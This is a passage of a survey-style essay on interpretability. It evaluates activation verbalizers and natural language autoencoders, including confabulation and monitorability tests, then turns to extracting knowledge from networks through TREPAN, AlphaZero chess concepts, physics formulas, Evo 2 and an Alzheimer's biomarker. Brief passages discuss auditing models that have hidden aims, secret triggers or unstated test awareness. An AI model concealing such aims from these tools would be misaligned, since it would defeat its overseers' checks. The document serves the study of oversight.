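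*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained to read a target model's activations reveals the target's knowledge or only what was in the prompt. On six kinds of factual question from earlier studies, a Llama model trained this way averaged 64%. The same model without that training, given only the original text, also averaged 64%. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, and an ordinary Llama answering from the reconstructed text averaged 64% too. The model trained to read activations might still have been reading the target's knowledge, but these questions could not show it.

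They therefore trained target models on biographies of invented people, with details such as favourite foods and sports. A verbalizer that had not been trained on the biographies scored 0% on every kind of question, although the target had learned the answers. In the reverse experiment, the verbalizer had been trained on the biographies and the target had not, so a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. Instead, it gave the answers from the biographies 12% to 45% of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so the lower scores may be close to guessing, but 45% is hard to explain unless the verbalizer was using what it had learned in its own training.

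Karvonen and colleagues answered with their own version of the test, in which invented people are randomly assigned real favourites, such as pizza. Their oracles had not been trained on the biographies, and the prompt contained only a name. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models not trained to read activations. Li and colleagues' trained Llama verbalizer had averaged under 4% on a similar dataset. The extra correct answers must have come from the target's activations, so oracles can extract some private knowledge, though not much. The task was also easier than naming invented foods, because the oracles already had the concept of pizza.

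*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists recovered text as a reason why oracles are hard to evaluate. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) addressed this problem by looking for facts that a model reports poorly even when it can read the text. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few activations than when it read the document itself. Copying the document could not produce that improvement. However, the verbalizer is also a trained language model and may have made some of the inferences itself.

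The training objective of NLAs has a further weakness. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that rebuilding an activation requires only enough information to identify it, which a false description can provide. Similarly, if everyone in an office calls their tallest colleague "the basketball player", the name identifies the right person even if that person has never played basketball.

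*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well a model could match activations to their written descriptions, using 40 conversations. The model picked the right description every time when the alternatives described other activations. In a second test, the alternatives were fluent copies of the true description with one claim made false, and the model picked the true version in only 56–64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

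In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. Using only the NLAs' descriptions, another language model correctly answered 79–86% of classification questions about the original text. But 76–93% of the descriptions' claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA produced three other names.

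These percentages overstate how much is false, because a description can be correct without support in the text. If a model suspects a test but doesn't write so, a description that mentions the suspicion counts as unsupported, even though it is what a researcher hopes to find. This explanation does not apply to invented names, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already warned about. They advise readers to trust broad themes more than details, and claims that recur at several tokens more than those that appear once.

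Lek and colleagues also found that unsupported claims and poor writing increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their own models. The increase may be partly because the reconstructor makes a single guess. If four equally likely activations point up, down, left and right, the description "horizontal" rules out two of them. But left and right average to zero, so the best single guess is zero with or without the description. Training therefore doesn't reward the description, even though it is true and useful. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions that help to recover an activation from a noisy copy, where knowing "horizontal" does help. It kept the gains in useful information while slowing the growth of unsupported claims. Bazzani and Mossing instead used a language model to reward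 true claims and penalise false ones in a short final stage of training, which also made the descriptions more accurate.

More accurate descriptions of the text don't guarantee insight into the model's reasoning. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) used about 900 maths problems that a model had to solve without writing out any steps. Their answer to whether open-weight NLAs reveal the hidden steps is "possibly, but definitely not reliably". They think reconstruction is still too coarse to track the small differences between activations that may carry important details.

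The prediction test in *Would this change your answer?* is closer to practical use. The agent could query a tool up to five times before estimating whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing report that with several tools, including NLAs, the agent predicted no better than with the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, better verbalizers won't help much with these predictions.

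### A second opaque system

Karvonen and colleagues describe their method as "black-box interpretability" because an oracle doesn't show how it reached its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led an NLA to a particular statement. Anyone who accepts such a statement without checking it has to trust two networks that nobody can read.

A verbalizer's answer becomes usable knowledge when people can confirm it without relying on the verbalizer. In the case of the Russian answers, the faulty training data would count as evidence even if the NLA had guessed. In another case, Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator rigged to return 492 and reported the correct answer, 491. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and a circuit-tracing graph showed the same.

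Some answers can't be checked this way, including whether a model privately believes it is in a test. People still trust thermometers without understanding them, because the readings have been right whenever someone could check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the NLA measure in a similar way, by making test prompts more realistic and by steering the model towards or away from recognising tests. The measure moved in the expected direction each time, apart from a few differences too small to tell from noise. This is fair evidence that it tracks something real in Opus 4.6. It is weaker evidence for a future model with a hidden aim, because nobody can calibrate the tool on such cases beforehand.

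When a verbalizer starts as a copy of its target, it is harder to tell whether an answer came from the activation or from the copy's own weights. The NLA that exposed the hidden aim started as a copy of the suspect model, so its weights already contained traces of the invented Oxford study. The source of the answer may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it does matter to an investigator who wants to know what the model was using on a particular prompt. Here the activation seems to have mattered, since an NLA trained on a later layer of the same model didn't mention the scoring system. Such copies may also be unable to express some information. For example, a model with a secret trigger may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

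### Learning from the model in conversation

In 2025, Been Kim and colleagues proposed a different role for AI assistants, which they call agentic interpretability. A person talks with the model instead of using a tool to inspect a passive network, and the model tries to help the person understand it. The model works out what the person already knows and adapts its explanations. The person gradually builds a mental picture of the model and uses that picture to ask better questions.

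A doctor might ask a model why it rates one scan as more worrying than another. The model could find out which signs the doctor already looks for, then choose pairs of scans that differ only in a sign the doctor has missed. The doctor would predict the model's ratings of new scans, and the model would use the doctor's mistakes to choose the next examples. The aim is to teach people concepts, possibly including some that no human expert has yet, so a correct explanation that nobody understands counts as a failure.

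Kim and colleagues accept that this approach gives up some completeness to allow interaction, and that it suits cooperative models better than possibly deceptive ones. The approach is also hard to evaluate, because the person's replies are part of the method. Two people may learn different things from the same model, and researchers can't erase a person's memory to rerun a conversation.

Accepting a verbalizer's answer unchecked means trusting the model's account of itself. Researchers can test what the person has learned without that trust, by checking whether the doctor predicts the model's outputs on new scans better than before. A persuasive but false explanation should fail this test, at least for the kinds of cases tested. The test offers little protection against a model that misbehaves only on cases the doctor doesn't think to try.

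## Knowledge that people have taken from networks and used

A doctor who learns to read scans better by talking with a model has gained knowledge about patients rather than about the network. Other doctors can check this knowledge on new patients, even if nobody understands how the model works. Researchers have tried to extract such knowledge from neural networks since at least the 1990s.

### Decision trees from the 1990s

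In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, a program that describes a trained network as a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is above a certain value, that ends in a prediction. Networks often predicted better than trees learned from the same data, but people could read the trees, so Craven and Shavlik wanted a tree that kept most of the network's accuracy. They were motivated partly by scientific discovery, because a network may pick up relationships in the data that nobody had recognised as important.

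TREPAN builds a decision tree from a network's classifications of examples, without using its weights. An ordinary tree-learning program divides its training data at every question, so it has few examples left for choosing the last questions. Because the network can classify any example, TREPAN makes up more for it to classify. It fills in their values at random, about as often as they occur in the real data and consistently with the answers to earlier questions in the tree. It considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question.

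To decide which branch to extend next, TREPAN calculates

reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the share of cases that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is how often the tree and the network agree on them. The branch's score is its reach multiplied by the rate of disagreement. A branch with 40% of the cases and 90% agreement scores 0.04. One with 10% of the cases and 50% agreement scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first.

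Craven and Shavlik judged the finished trees by accuracy (how often they were right), fidelity to the network, and comprehensibility. They had no good way to measure comprehensibility, so they used tree size instead.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Ordinary tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity | Questions in ordinary tree | Questions in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
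| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters (DNA where a cell starts reading a gene) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the ordinary ones on every task, though the difference on the promoters task could have been due to chance. They also had fewer questions, but that count slightly understates their complexity, because a TREPAN question can combine several conditions, such as "at least two of these three".

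Fidelity in this sense is much weaker than faithfulness, since it covers only the final answers and not the steps that lead to them. That hardly matters to someone who wants to learn about heart disease. Imperfect fidelity can even be harmless, because some of the answers a tree fails to copy are the network's mistakes. On the promoter task, the tree disagreed with the network in 14.3% of cases but was only 3 percentage points less accurate. The task has two possible answers, so either the tree or the network must be right whenever they disagree, and the figures imply that the tree was right in about 40% of those cases.

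### Using a model as a microscope

TREPAN works from a network's answers alone. In 2019 Evan Hubinger's post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* described a more ambitious proposal called microscope AI. Developers would train a model to predict some body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and let people act on that knowledge. The model would never act in the world. Hubinger's example is Google Translate. People use it for its output, but a microscope would give them access to all the knowledge about language implicit in the model's weights.

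The proposal was partly a safety measure, because a model that people only study has fewer opportunities to do harm than an agent. According to Hubinger, Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents and had more hope for other uses of interpretability. A group of developers with a long lead over its rivals might be able to rely on microscopes for a while. Companies have since built agents, but scientists can still study a model to find out what it has learned about the world.

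### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess champions

The clearest test of this idea on people comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without seeing human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that its activations still came to represent many concepts that human players use (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all former or reigning world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

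AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations and evaluating them with a neural network. Schut and colleagues began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% of the points in a match. Their different choices therefore indicated things AlphaZero had learned late in training.

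For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with others that its search had rejected. They looked for a direction v for which v · z was higher at each step of the preferred continuation than at the same step of the rejected ones, where z is the list of activations at that step. Of these directions, they chose the one with the smallest |v₁| + |v₂| + …, so that v would tend to use few activations. For example, if z had only three numbers, and only the middle one was consistently higher in the preferred continuation, v could be (0, 1, 0). For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the comparison. They searched mainly in two late layers, where AlphaZero's own games produced a wider variety of activations than human games did.

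Most of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice:

- *Teachability.* They found other positions that fitted the same direction and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
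- *Novelty.* They tried to rebuild each direction v from the main directions in the activations for AlphaZero's games, and then from those for human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match. This eliminated 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

The novelty filter compares recorded games, so a concept could pass because grandmasters know it but seldom get to use it.

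The positions that fitted a surviving concept became puzzles, with AlphaZero's choice as the solution. Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
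|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which doesn't match the scores next to it.)

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight's square and provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the position around Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, a few moves later. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

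All four players improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Because scores change by whole puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.3 for any set of changes that fits those counts. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven, which is still encouraging but much weaker evidence of a real improvement.

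The larger problem is that the grandmasters, unlike the student network, had no control group. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player may look harder for surprising moves, whatever concept the puzzle illustrates. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that champions already look for such moves routinely. They could have tested it by showing some players equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the later puzzles. It would also have been useful to compare the grandmasters with players who spent the same time studying AlphaZero's games in the ordinary way, since many professionals already do that. Schut and colleagues reasonably call the study a proof of concept.

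### Formulas for forces and dark matter

In physics, researchers hope to extract a formula from the network. Symbolic regression tries many combinations of variables and operations to find a short formula that fits the data. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the method soon becomes impractical.

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used a neural network to split the search for a law's formula into smaller searches. Suppose a law combines two unknown functions, each with a billion candidate formulas. Searching for both at once requires checking 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ pairs. If a network first learns the two functions in separate parts, researchers can fit a formula to each part separately, which requires only 2 × 10⁹ checks.

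The structure of the group's network matched the physics. One part computed a "message" for each pair of particles, the network added up the messages each particle received, and another part turned the total into an acceleration. The messages therefore had the same role as forces. The researchers trained the network on simulated particles whose force laws they knew, then checked whether the messages matched the true forces.

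With ordinary training, the messages scored at most 0.036 in the eight simulations reported, on a scale from 0 (no linear match) to 1 (a perfect linear match). When the group limited each message to as many numbers as there were dimensions of space, the scores rose to at least 0.947. Penalizing large messages worked about as well in six of the simulations but failed almost completely in the two with electric charges. As with the sparse models of Gao and colleagues, the network was readable mainly because researchers had trained it to be.

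After this check on known laws, the group applied the method to a problem without a known answer and found a new formula that predicts how concentrated dark matter is at one place from the masses of nearby structures. The formulas from this method also worked better than the network itself on data unlike the training data. That is a success here because the goal is to find the law, although it counted as a mismatch when the goal was to describe the modulo-113 network completely. The dark matter data came from a simulation, so the formula is so far knowledge about simulated matter.

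*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, describes a follow-up in which researchers trained a similar network on 30 years of real movements of the Sun, planets and large moons. Symbolic regression then recovered a force law equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation. This is good evidence that the method can find a true law in a network, although physicists already knew this law.

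### Features in a genome model

Biologists have more to gain from such methods, because they have few equations and a great deal of data that no person can read. Evo 2 is a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA, from all domains of life. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that the model learned, without labels, to represent the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, the places where certain proteins attach to DNA, and elements of protein structure.

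Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes how the company found many of these features in 2025 by training SAEs on one of the model's later layers. Goodfire and the Arc Institute, the non-profit behind Evo 2, then compared the features with biologists' annotations. The comparison shows that the features are real biological patterns, but it can confirm only patterns that someone has already annotated. The same limit applies to Goodfire's later study of how Evo 2 represents the tree of life.

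An outside group has since tested one feature, which responds to prophages (viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome). *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. LeAnn Lindsey led the group, which is unconnected with Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. The feature marked the prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. After the group cleaned up the signal, the feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79.

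The feature therefore tracks something real, but someone who only wants to find prophages would do better with the conventional tool. The same study also combined the predictions of several genome models and found 305 candidate regions that were missing from the published annotations. A manual review classed 22 of them as likely viruses. This may be new knowledge, but it came from the models' predictions and required no knowledge of how the models work internally.

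### A possible blood signal for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's best-known scientific result concerns Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights built by the AI neuroscience company Prima Mente. Pleiades can help detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Earlier research had linked the disease to a pattern of chemical marks on DNA called methylation, so the researchers expected the model to rely mostly on methylation.

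Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) reports that probes detected information about both methylation and fragment length in the model's last layer. To find out which mattered for the diagnosis, the team trained an SAE and estimated how much each feature affected the result. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Researchers already study fragment lengths to detect cancer, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically tried them for Alzheimer's.

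The team then built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths, without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 candidates, they kept the 11 that were most consistently informative in a group of 81 people. They tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate study. The scores below are on the same scale as those for the probes for harmful intent, where guessing scores 0.5.

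| Information used | Score in the separate group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment lengths | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

This is the closest anyone has come to using a model as a microscope. Researchers found an idea they hadn't expected inside a model, then tested it in people without using the model. Testing it in a separate group also guards against chance matches, since some of the 2,478 candidates could have fit the 81 people by luck.

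But 25 people is a very small sample, and the intervals overlap so much that the result only weakly supports the claim that fragment lengths work better than methylation. Goodfire also says the lengths might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. The people who proposed the signal ran the test themselves, and larger studies were still under way when they published.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells interpretability tools and lists Prima Mente as a customer on its website. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the work the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse engineering a foundation model (a large model trained for general use). The technical report describes the work more cautiously, as an early proof of concept. Fragment length is a promising hypothesis but not yet an established biomarker.

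### Why incomplete knowledge is more useful here

Some of these results used SAEs, which did badly when researchers wanted to detect or control a particular concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute the difference to whether researchers know the concept at the start. In a search for discoveries, the concept is what they are trying to find. For example, a researcher who asks what makes people click on a headline might get a list of features that predict clicks and find "surprise" among them. The researcher already knew what surprise was, but not that it mattered here. A probe can't produce such a list, because someone has to choose its concept beforehand.

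Researchers can also test a scientific claim without relying on the network it came from. Even if Goodfire's description of Pleiades is wrong, fragment lengths might still reveal Alzheimer's, and researchers could settle that question with blood samples. But a claim that a model has no hidden aim is about the model itself, so researchers have to test it with the same uncertain tools that produced it, or wait for the model to misbehave.

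Mistakes and omissions also matter less in discovery than in auditing. Suppose a tool suggests 20 hypotheses that each cost 1 unit to test, and two turn out to be true and worth 50 units each. The net gain is 80 units, even if the tool missed a hundred other discoveries in the network. But if an auditor finds two of ten dangerous faults, the other eight are still in the model. Discovery's advantage shrinks when tests are expensive, since a false lead that reaches a clinical trial can waste several years and a great deal of money.

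Finally, the easiest alternative to looking inside a network is to ask it what it knows, but this is often impossible. People can ask a language model, but not Evo 2, which takes in and produces only DNA, so there are fewer alternatives to looking inside it.

### What is hard to take out

These cases are a selection of successes. A company that examines a model and learns nothing has little reason to publish a report, so nobody knows how many attempts were made for each discovery. Schut and colleagues are unusual in reporting how many candidates they discarded.

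Much of the extracted knowledge was also already known, including Newton's law, the parts of a gene and the tree of life. It would be hard to trust a new formula from a method that couldn't recover an old one, but these checks make the record seem to contain more discoveries than it does. The clearest candidates for new knowledge are the chess concepts, the dark matter formula and the fragment lengths, and each still needs a larger or more independent test.

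Some knowledge may be too diffuse to write down. Craven and Shavlik limited TREPAN's trees to 15 questions and warned that in some fields only a very large tree would match the network closely. The AlphaZero concepts never received proper names. Schut and colleagues describe one as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but say that any such label oversimplifies. They could still teach the concepts because chess champions can learn a pattern from examples without anyone stating it. Few other fields have learners that skilled, puzzles that short and a score that immediately shows whether the lesson worked.

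Olah expected this to become harder as models improve. According to Hubinger, models' concepts become clearer as the models approach human ability, then stay clear but become increasingly "alien" beyond it. If so, people will find it hardest to extract knowledge from the models that contain the most knowledge new to them.
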